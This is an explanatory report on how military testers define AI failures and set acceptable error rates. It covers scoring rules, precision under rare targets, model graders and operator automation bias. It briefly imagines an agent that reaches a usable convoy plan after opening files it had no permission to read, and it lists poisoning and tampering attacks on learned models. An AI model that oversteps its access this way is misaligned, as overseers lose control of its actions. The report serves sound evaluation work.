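# Setting acceptable error thresholds for stochastic AI in defense test and evaluation

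## How defense testing works and what is different about AI

Test and evaluation is how a military finds out whether a weapon, sensor or piece of software does what its users need before buying it in quantity and sending it to units. No system works every time, so someone has to decide how often it may fail. An error threshold is the highest failure rate that a stated authority will tolerate, for a defined failure under defined conditions. Setting one is harder for a system that contains artificial intelligence (AI) than for an artillery shell. Both are stochastic, meaning that only probabilities can describe their behavior, so this property explains little of the added difficulty, although people often cite it.

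### From a requirement to a fielding decision

Most of the public rules come from the United States, where the Department of Defense divides testing into developmental and operational. Contractors and government engineers run developmental testing while the design is still changing, to find faults and check the system against its specifications. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study by the Secretary of Defense's outside advisers, describes developmental testing as verification (the system meets its requirements) and operational testing as validation (the system performs as intended). A target recognizer could pass developmental testing but fail operational testing, for instance by scoring well on the contractor's imagery but sending its alerts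 too late for a crew to act on them. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, also lists live-fire testing, which examines how well a combat-ready system survives attack or destroys its targets.

Performance requirements start with the user, in practice a command or office that speaks for the troops who will operate the system. Program documents express the user's need as numbers, usually in pairs: a threshold value, the least the user will accept, and an objective value, what the user would like. The Department of Defense's manual for test planning, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), requires every plan to identify the performance requirements "as determined by the user". On paper, then, the user sets the tolerable failure rate and the testers inherit it. The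 process for approving requirements has changed since the manual was published. An August 2025 Department of Defense memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, began to dismantle the old joint approval system and left each military service responsible for its own requirements. The replacement process took over on January 15, 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers.

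A program manager then runs the development and pays for the tests. Under the governing instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manager must charter a test team early that includes testers, users, safety officers, intelligence staff and experts in fields such as statistics and AI. The team is supposed to help draft the requirements before it writes its master plan, to confirm that they can be measured and tested. The manager must also schedule time to fix the problems that the tests uncover.

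A major weapon then goes through three decision points. Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology, Milestone B starts full engineering development (where much of the developmental testing happens), and Milestone C permits the first limited production. Initial operational testing comes next, using units representative of the production version. An official called the milestone decision authority weighs the results and decides whether to go to full-rate production. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional loop for aircraft, in which a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Urgent purchases, rapid prototypes and software follow different routes, some with lighter forms of operational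 test.

Each service has an operational test agency, outside the program office, that plans and runs operational tests and writes its own evaluation. Contractor employees may take part in these tests only in the roles they would fill in real operations. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent overseer of this testing. For programs on the DOT&E oversight list, operational testing cannot start until the director has approved the plan. DOT&E staff then analyze the data separately from the agency. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense, the decision authority and Congress, but neither the director nor the agency makes the production decision.

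This structure is changing. GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. The office has since removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). GAO also reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

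### What a testable threshold contains

A testable threshold specifies what counts as a failure, the acceptable failure rate, the conditions under which that rate applies, and the confidence level required. The requirement "The system shall identify enemy vehicles with 95% accuracy" gives only a rate, so no tester could fairly pass or fail a system against it.

A figure of 95% accuracy does not define a failure, which could be an enemy vehicle that the system overlooks, a civilian truck that it labels as enemy, or either one. The unit of counting matters as much. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a visual inspection model that classified single images with 95% accuracy, but some items took up to 30 images each. If one wrong image makes the verdict on an item wrong, and errors are independent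 across images, the chance of a wrong verdict on a 30-image item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The model therefore has a failure rate of 5% or 78.5%, depending on whether a trial (one scored opportunity to succeed or fail) is an image or a 30-image item. If errors are concentrated in a few items, the true per-item rate would be lower, though still at least 5%.

The most basic omission is the rate. If a system must "reliably" identify vehicles, the supplier can call 85% reliable, the user can insist on 99%, and the tester cannot tell from the requirement who is right.

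If a requirement sets an error limit without specifying the test conditions, whoever chooses the mix of trials can determine whether the system passes. Suppose a recognizer fails on 2% of vehicles by day and 20% by night, and the limit is 5%. With nine daytime trials for every night trial, the expected failure rate is 3.8%, which is within the limit. With an even split, the same recognizer has an expected failure rate of 11% and clearly fails.

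The confidence level determines how much evidence is enough. Suppose a tester runs 20 trials and sees no failures. A system that fails 10% of the time, twice the limit, would produce the same result about 12% of the time. The supplier may consider 20 trials enough while the tester wants 200, and a requirement with no stated confidence level gives no basis for choosing between them. The Department of Defense manual calls for test plans to describe the test environment, the sample size and, "where appropriate", statistical measures such as confidence. A plan can therefore omit the confidence level, and if the requirement omits it too, whoever designs the test decides how much evidence is enough.

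A repaired version might read, "The system shall label no more than 5% of civilian trucks as military vehicles, counted per truck, at ranges up to three kilometers, with day and night in equal shares, demonstrated at 95% confidence." A tester can plan a test from this version, although any of those choices could be disputed.

Three statistical terms recur in arguments over such tests. A confidence level is how often the test procedure would give a correct bound on the failure rate if testers repeated it many times. A result "at 95% confidence" does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good enough, although officials and engineers often read it that way. Consumer's risk is the probability that a test accepts a system whose true failure rate is unacceptable. The troops bear the consequences of that mistake. Producer's risk is the probability that a test rejects a system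 whose true failure rate is good enough, which wastes the supplier's work and can deny the troops a useful system. With a fixed number of trials, a stricter pass mark lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's risk. Running more trials can reduce both.

### Older weapons were never deterministic

Militaries have long specified weapons in probabilities, contrary to the common claim that defense testing developed around deterministic machines and that AI breaks it by introducing chance. The reliability of a munition is the fraction of rounds that function. Engineers express the accuracy of a bomb or missile as a circular error probable, the radius of the circle inside which half of the rounds should land. A radar specification gives the probability of detecting a target of a certain size at a certain range, together with a tolerable rate of false alarms. These figures describe performance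 over many trials and do not guarantee the result of any single one.

The current Department of Defense instruction calls for statistical inference throughout, including Bayesian methods, which update an earlier estimate as new results arrive. It also has live-fire testers work out how many weapons it takes to achieve the desired effect on a target.

The National Academies conclude that the Air Force's established test processes fail when applied to AI. Those processes have an end point and a clear line between developmental and operational testing, whereas AI models go through repeated cycles of training, evaluation and retraining. The Defense Science Board, however, considers today's processes "generally adequate" for automatic target recognition aimed at major combat equipment, because the targets and sensors change slowly, training data exist for different environments, and testers can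 measure identification rates and false positives. Both conclusions rest on expert judgment rather than a controlled comparison. Neither body attributes the problem to randomness, and their conclusions are compatible if the problem is the pace of change.

### Four kinds of variation

Calling an AI system stochastic also blurs together several things that a tester has to handle differently.

| Variation | What stays the same | What differs | How a tester observes it |
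|---|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Model and input | The output, when the software draws on chance | Repeat the same input |
| Between inputs | Model | The scene, signal or question | Draw many different inputs |
| Between retrained models | The task, and sometimes the training data | The model's internal settings | Test each new version |
| Over time | Model | The world, the sensor or the users | Keep measuring after fielding |

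Many military models give the same output each time they receive the same input. An image classifier, for example, normally has fixed parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and no random step when it runs, so the same picture, processed on the same hardware and software, yields the same label. Variation between runs gets most of the attention because it is easy to notice in chatbots, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

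Such a model still has an error rate. Imagine 1,000 pictures, of which a fixed classifier mislabels 50. Run the set again and it mislabels the same 50. There is no chance anywhere in the machine, yet a crew that meets one of those thousand scenes at random faces a 5% probability of a wrong label, because chance decides which scene they meet. In symbols, let $p(x)$ be how frequently input $x$ turns up in use and $e(x)$ the probability that the model gets it wrong. The failure rate is then

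$$r = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x).$$

Each $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for a model with fixed outputs, but can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for a model whose outputs vary between runs. The sum has the same form in both cases, and a threshold on $r$ means the same thing. Switching off a model's randomness makes its errors repeatable, which helps engineers trace them, but it does not by itself make them rarer.

Retraining adds variation because training usually involves chance, for example in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Two models trained on identical data can each mislabel 50 pictures in a thousand, but not the same 50, so a test score applies only to the version tested. Even if the model stays the same, $p(x)$ can change over time, for example when an opponent adopts new vehicles, a unit moves from desert to forest, or a technician replaces a camera. The Department of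 Defense instruction has program managers set measurable triggers, such as the passage of time or a change of mission, for checking whether performance has drifted.

### What AI changes

With AI, testers mainly lose the physics that lets them test a few points and infer the rest. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a target twice as far away returns one-sixteenth of the signal, and an engineer with good data at one range can predict performance at another. No comparable law links a neural network's accuracy in haze to its accuracy in snow. This is the central point of *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from DTE&A, the Pentagon office for developmental testing. It argues that testing a system with very many possible states is feasible only if testers can interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them,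 and that machine learning lacks the theory for doing so. It adds that these systems often change chaotically in response to small changes in the input. That is somewhat too strong as a general description, since many models get worse gradually as, say, fog thickens, and testers can fit a curve to the scores. But they have no theory to predict where the curve will stop holding.

Errors also cluster on certain inputs. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the cause with a flexible curve fitted to 11 noisy points scattered along a parabola. The curve follows the parabola closely where the points are dense and accurate. It strays in a wide gap between two points, but still returns a value there without any sign of error. A trained model does the same on inputs that its training data barely cover. Errors can also cluster near inputs that the data cover heavily. In another of their examples, a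 language model is given a question that plainly identifies a surgeon as a boy's father, and it answers that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Its training text contained many copies of a well-known riddle with that answer, and the model repeated it despite the question's wording.

Conventional equipment also fails more often under certain conditions. A fuze may stick in extreme cold, for example, but engineers usually know enough to suspect the cold and include it in the test plan. Test results can be reported separately for slices, which are subsets of conditions such as night or snow, but a learned model may fail in a slice that no specialist would think to list. An overall failure rate of 2% can then hide a slice in which the model is nearly always wrong. The National Academies treat it as certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

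Some AI systems may need updates faster than the defense testing process was designed to handle. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. By contrast, the Defense Science Board says that AI systems that suppress improvised bombs may need changes within days or hours as the bomb makers adapt. It proposes automated tests for these systems, with a human tester reviewing the overall results. Electronic warfare systems that react to an enemy's signals may have to adapt faster than any person can respond. For those, the board would rely on input and output limits tested before deployment, and on alarms that flag data unlike anything in training.

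Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed system that learns continually, and they point out that developers of nearly all deployed models freeze the parameters before use. So although DTE&A calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past", testers usually have a definite version to test between updates. But they have little time to test it before the next one arrives, and they need to check each new version under the old conditions as well as the new, since retraining can fix one weakness and create another.

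Finally, an opponent can search for inputs that cause errors. Every weapon faces countermeasures, but a learned model can be attacked in additional ways. These include tampering with the training data, their labels, the model's parameters and the test data, according to the Defense Science Board, which drew on a list from the US standards agency. An enemy can also alter what the sensor detects without touching the software, a modern form of camouflage. A random sample of trials estimates how often failures occur when nobody is choosing the inputs. But once an opponent has found an input that fools the model and can reproduce it, the failure rate in combat depends on how often the opponent uses it.

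## Deciding what counts as an error

Testers need scoring rules before they can count failures. The rules specify what counts as one trial, which outcomes are failures, how serious each kind of failure is, and whether the test evaluates the model, the whole system, or the system together with its operator. These choices can change the measured failure rate more than tenfold with no change to the software.

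### Failure definitions and scoring conferences

In conventional reliability testing, the program office and the user's representatives agree on a written failure definition before the test. The US Army calls this the failure definition and scoring criteria. It lists the functions the equipment must perform and separates losses of function that abort a mission from those that only degrade it. It also lists exclusions, which for a howitzer might cover parts the crew replaces on schedule before they break and malfunctions caused by abuse, accident or ignoring the manual.

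During the test, data collectors write up every incident, whatever its cause. A scoring conference of program staff, user representatives, testers and evaluators then decides whether each incident is a failure, how severe it is, and whether to charge it to the hardware, the software, the crew or the maintainers.

Most of this carries over to AI, but a scoring conference depends on incident reports, and AI errors often produce none. A howitzer crew notices when the breech jams, but when a target recognizer overlooks a tank, nobody files a report unless the testers already know where the tank was. AI testing therefore needs ground truth, an independent record of what was present in each scene, and any mistakes in that record will cause mistakes in the score.

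The exclusion for crew error causes more trouble. Suppose a recognizer's manual requires the operator to verify every alert before acting, but an operator trusts a wrong label and fires on a civilian truck. A conference that applied the howitzer rule could charge this to the operator for ignoring the manual. If it did so every time, the recognizer would have a failure rate of zero however often it was wrong. A failure definition for AI needs an explicit rule for wrong outputs that a person accepts. The safest rule is probably to record both the model's error and the operator's, so that evaluators can calculate either rate later.

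### The unit of trial and the severity of a failure

The inspection model described earlier had a failure rate of 5% per image and as much as 78.5% per item. In video, the failure rate also depends on the unit counted, though less obviously. Suppose ten trucks pass a camera. Nine stay in view for 300 frames each, and the recognizer labels them correctly in every frame. The tenth appears for only 30 frames, and the recognizer mislabels it in all 30. The failure rate is 10% per truck but only 1.1% per frame. Scoring by frame gives the most weight to the objects that are easiest to see, because they appear in the most frames.

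The best unit for counting errors is usually the one somebody acts on. If an operator makes one decision per vehicle, the vehicle is the natural trial. If the system cues a missile launch, the engagement may be a better choice, because a label that is wrong for two seconds but right at the moment of firing does no harm.

Failures also differ in their consequences. The US military's standard for system safety classifies mishaps as catastrophic (which includes any death), critical, marginal or negligible. That scale measures harm to people, equipment and the environment, so it is of little use for ranking a missed opportunity to strike. A recognizer therefore needs its own severity classes. Mistaking one type of tank for another may change nothing, but mistaking an ambulance for a tank may get the people inside killed. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the error rate is 2% whether the system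 confused two types of tank 20 times or mistook 20 ambulances for tanks. A single limit on all errors treats these results as equal, so the failure definition should count errors in each severity class separately. How many errors to tolerate in each class is a separate decision.

### Accuracy when targets are rare

The most familiar score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of its classifications that are correct. It is a very poor measure of a system that searches for something rare.

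Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. Its recall, the share of targets it flags, is 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets it flags, is 2%. The results fit in a small table called a confusion matrix.

| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

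The system is right about 95 targets and 9,702 other objects, so its accuracy is 9,797 in 10,000, or about 98%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 95/293, or 32%, so about two alerts in three are wrong. Non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the targets do. A broken system that never gave an alert would have an accuracy of 99%, higher than the working one.

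If $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

On a test range where half of the objects are targets, the same system would have a precision of 98% without any improvement to the system itself. Testers like to put out plenty of targets because each one yields data on recall, but precision will be lower where targets are scarce. A precision requirement therefore has to state how common targets will be. To achieve 90% precision in the original scene with the same recall, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, roughly a nineteenth of its current rate.

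Limiting only one kind of error does not work either. Most detectors give an alert when a score passes an adjustable cutoff, and lowering the cutoff raises both recall and false alarms. A supplier with only a recall requirement could meet it by flagging everything.

The contract needs to define "false-alarm rate". Some people use the term for the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 68% here instead of 2%. Radar engineers often count false alarms per hour, which makes sense for a sensor that sweeps open ground, where there is no natural way to count non-targets.

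### Scoring without a single right answer

Testers who know what was in a scene can tell whether a recognizer labeled it correctly. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports can produce many acceptable summaries and many bad ones, and no answer key lists them all. The same is true of the results from an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria that graders apply to each output. In the clinical trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians who did not know each participant's group graded written diagnoses on the accuracy of the list of possible diseases, the evidence for and against each, and the recommended next steps. A rubric for an intelligence summary might ask whether the source reports support each statement and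 whether the places and unit names are correct.

Testers then need a rule for deciding which rubric scores count as failures. If they average the criteria, a summary with excellent prose and one wrong grid coordinate will score well, even though the coordinate could send a strike to the wrong place. For some criteria, a single miss should fail the whole output.

For agents, the rule also has to cover how they reach the result. An agent that plans a resupply convoy might deliver a usable plan after opening files it had no permission to read. It would pass if graders looked only at the plan. The scoring criteria should also specify whether a mistake counts if the agent notices and corrects it.

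Expert panels are slow and their members disagree, so many developers have a second language model do the grading. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how the grader's own errors distort the result. Let $\theta$ be the true share of acceptable outputs, $q_1$ the probability that the grader passes an acceptable output, and $q_0$ the probability that it fails an unacceptable one. The share of outputs that the grader passes is then, on average,

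$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

In their example, the grader passes 90% of acceptable outputs and fails 70% of unacceptable ones, so a true failure rate of $r$ appears as $0.1 + 0.6r$. A flawless system seems to fail 10% of the time, and with enough trials it would almost certainly fail a test with a 5% limit. A system that fails half the time seems to fail 40% of the time. The two kinds of grading error cancel out only when the true failure rate is 25%. The grader also makes systems look more alike than they are, since a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six.

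If testers know $q_0$ and $q_1$, they can solve the equation for $\theta$ and remove the bias. In practice they have to estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people and the model have both graded, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 5%, and testers have unlimited machine-graded outputs and a calibration set of 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% confidence interval for the corrected failure rate of about plus or minus nine percentage points, which is too wide to check a 5% limit. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen outputs, the interval would be about plus or minus three points.

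A more accurate grader would change that comparison, and Lee and colleagues identify the conditions under which a calibrated model grader beats human grading alone. But correcting for a poor grader is hard. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that small calibration sets can make corrected estimates unstable, and that diagnostic checks can reveal an unreliable comparison between models without fixing it. The correction also treats the human verdicts as correct, and it works only if the grader errs as often on the test outputs as on the calibration set. A grader calibrated on logistics questions may do worse on targeting questions.

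### Whether the model, the system or the team is on trial

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests of datasets, the models trained on them, and the systems that contain those models. It also calls for tests of human-machine teaming and of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. Passing at one level does not guarantee passing at the next. The display may attach a correct label to the wrong vehicle, or the crew may disbelieve a correct display. In 1988, for example, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

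Testing a model alone can overstate how much it will help the people who use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

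Scoring a human-AI team requires at least two numbers. Suppose an operator reviews the 293 alerts from the surveillance example and dismisses 90% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. About 20 false and 76 true alerts remain. Precision rises from 32% to 79%, but recall falls from 95% to 76%. An operator who dismissed every alert would catch all 198 false ones but also discard all 95 true ones. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure how well people catch AI errors together with how well they leave correct output alone.

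### Whether operators catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong AI output, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good output. The few military studies find less automation bias than critics of military AI tend to assume.

Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from pictures shown for seven or ten seconds. Each cadet answered, received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials. Among 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age, the rate was 9.0%. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so military training is only one possible reason for the gap.

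These percentages also depend on which trials the researchers counted. The 3.9% is 20 switches in 516 trials, but the AI's advice was right by design in about half of those, so the cadets had no error to catch in them. When the researchers counted only the trials with wrong advice, they used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The study's figure for algorithm aversion seems less reliable. The study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, counting any unchanged answer as a rejection. It says the AI had contradicted the cadet's first answer in all of these trials. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524 trials whether or not the AI disagreed, which is almost exactly the number counted. Many of the "rejections" are therefore probably cases in which the cadet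 was already right and the AI agreed.

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its authors, summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias. This is good evidence against blanket deference, but a lower approval rate doesn't show that participants caught the AI's errors. People who distrust all of an AI's recommendations may reject good ones as often as bad ones.

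Closing the gap also does not prove that the extra detail improved anyone's judgment. An experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, found that explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

Medical studies find more deference, even among trained professionals. In the trial with the three blinded graders, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received advice without deliberate errors. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from the bad advice.

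Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Stuck on Suggestions* by having 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the study also found a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as wrong advice overturning an initially correct judgment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A test that only counts overturned judgments would miss that effect.

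The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

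Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this spread. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An operator who must fill in a form to overrule an alert may therefore correct fewer errors than one who can dismiss it with a click.

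Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for military users, improving a model could make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain. Testers therefore cannot multiply a model's error rate by a standard human miss rate. They have to test typical operators with the actual interface at a realistic pace, and include enough wrong outputs to measure how many the operators catch.

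### Changing the score after the test

Even a careful definition of failure leaves some trials in doubt, and how scorers treat them can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a recognizer is allowed to mislabel at most 5% of civilian trucks and is tested on 400. It clearly mislabels 16. In another 40 trials, smoke or trees hide so much of the truck that the scorers cannot agree on whether the system had a fair chance. If they drop those trials, the failure rate is 16/360, or 4.4%, and the system passes. If they keep them and the system was wrong in half, the rate is 36/400, or 9%, and it fails. Doubtful trials are usually harder than the rest, so excluding them can make the failure rate look too low.

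Exclusions can still be legitimate. Kahn and colleagues left out their harder rounds, in which one identifying feature of the aircraft was hidden, because participants could not have checked the AI's advice. That made sense for isolating automation bias, but an acceptance test that dropped partly hidden aircraft would omit cases in which a crew most needs help.

Redefining failure after the test has a similar effect. Suppose the recognizer mislabels 30 of 400 trucks, a rate of 7.5%. The program office then argues that a wrong label should not count if the system corrected it within five seconds, which removes 14 failures and lowers the rate to 4%. The new rule may be sensible, and the user might have accepted it before the test, but the program office proposed it knowing the result it would give. If an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing under each of two definitions, letting the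 program office pick the better result afterwards can raise the consumer's risk to as much as 10%. The confidence level in the test report would then be wrong.

Conventional scoring conferences can leave a failure out of an adjusted estimate, while keeping it in the original score, if the members agree that a design change would have prevented it. This is reasonable for a cracked bracket on a gun, because engineers can show that a thicker bracket holds and that the rest of the gun is unaffected. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because it can introduce new errors while fixing old ones. If a conference counts retraining as a fix, its adjusted estimate is for a model that nobody has tested.

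The best protection is to write the rules for doubtful trials before the test and to have scorers apply them without seeing the system's output. If the scorers still cannot settle some trials, they can report the failure rate twice, counting those trials first as successes and then as failures. For the 40 half-hidden trucks, the two rates are 4% and 14%, so the official deciding whether to accept the system can see how much the result depends on how those trials are scored.

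## Choosing the number

Once failure is defined, someone still has to decide how many failures are too many. US policy on AI testing does not set that number. The main document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It describes AI models as "often complex and stochastic" and requires every test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, but it sets no minimum for any of them. Developers may have to repeat training until the model reaches the performance defined "during the requirements management process". The user therefore has to set the number, as with other systems.

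The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI (including language models) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It still requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which are mainly a fault of generative models. The Pentagon had not revised the manual by July 2026, according to the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as recent as July 10. By then the department was under orders to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

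It makes sense not to set one threshold for every system, since an error rate of 5% might be fine for sorting maintenance records but appalling for selecting targets. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that the right amount of testing depends on context, including urgency, the user's needs, and the risks of both fielding a system and going without it. The right threshold also depends on context. Not specifying a method for deriving it is harder to defend. Four methods are available, and they can give very different thresholds for the same system.

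### Working backward from tolerable harm

Suppose a commander expects a system to take part in 500 engagements and will accept at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrongful, meaning that it hits someone or something the force would not have attacked had it known the truth. If each engagement has the same probability $p$ of being wrongful, independently of the others, then

$$1-(1-p)^{500} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 1-0.95^{1/500} \approx 0.0001.$$

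The limit is about 1 wrongful engagement in 10,000.

That limit applies to the system and its operators together. If operators independently catch a share $c$ of the model's errors, the remaining $1-c$ lead to wrongful engagements, so the model itself may err at a rate of up to $p/(1-c)$.

| Share of model errors that operators catch | Highest tolerable model error rate, per engagement |
|---|---|
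| 90% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| None | About 1 in 10,000 |

An assumption about how many errors people catch can therefore loosen the software requirement by a factor of ten. A catch rate of 20% is plausible, since inexperienced radiologists did about that well in the mammography study described earlier. Soldiers with a targeting display may do better or worse, but a program that assumes 90% should have to demonstrate that rate.

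Operators' errors may also not be independent of the model's. Operators may catch 90% of the mistakes that testers plant in an exercise but far fewer of the model's own, because the camouflage or poor light that caused the model's error also misleads them. If they catch only 40% of the model's own mistakes, the tolerable model error rate falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,000.

Engineers then have to convert the limit into the unit they test. If the system examines 100 civilian vehicles for every engagement, and a wrong label on any of them could lead to a strike, 1 error in 1,000 engagements becomes 1 in 100,000 vehicles. According to the Department of Defense manual, most AI systems are also expected to contain several models. If three models work in sequence and an error by any one could cause a wrongful engagement, engineers have to divide the allowance among them. An equal split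 allows each model about 1 error in 3,000 engagements.

This method starts from an outcome that a commander can understand, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to dispute. But the 5% and the 500 engagements are both judgments. If the campaign grows to 5,000 engagements, the tolerable rate falls to about 1 in 100,000, although the system is no worse than before. The requirement therefore depends on how heavily commanders will use a system that may still be years from delivery. The method also tends to produce rates so low that an ordinary test cannot verify them.

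A more basic objection is that it ignores what happens without the system. If the existing process would cause five wrongful engagements in 500 and the replacement would cause one, refusing the replacement means more people die.

### Comparing the system with what it replaces

The National Academies expect that users will always compare an AI capability with performance before it was introduced. Suppose human analysts mislabel 3% of civilian trucks and a recognizer mislabels 2%. Both exceed an error limit of 1 in 1,000, but a tester who rejected the recognizer for that reason would keep the worse process in service.

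Combat rarely provides the ground truth needed to measure the baseline, so the practical alternative is to test analysts on the same scenes as the model, under the same time pressure. The fair comparison is usually between the old process and people working with the AI, rather than between people and the AI alone. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a similar point in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, saying that humans and machines both make mistakes alone and that the aim is the best possible team of the two.

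Even a fair comparison of error rates can mislead if the AI changes the volume of work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). AI was only one of many reasons for that. But if a faster process lets a force strike twice as many targets, the force has to halve its old error rate to keep the number of wrongful strikes from rising. A comparison per target would count any smaller reduction as progress too, even though wrongful strikes would increase.

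Comparing the old and new processes also won't reveal errors they share. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 175 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Analysts and a model that both relied on the agency's database would have labeled the school a military building. Testers who also took their ground truth from that database would have scored both labels as correct.

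The baseline works best as a minimum standard. A system that does worse than the process it replaces needs another strong justification. Doing better is not enough if the old process was bad or if the new system makes a serious kind of error that the old process did not.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Both of those methods usually start with one kind of error, but decision theory can handle two if someone is willing to state how bad one is relative to the other.

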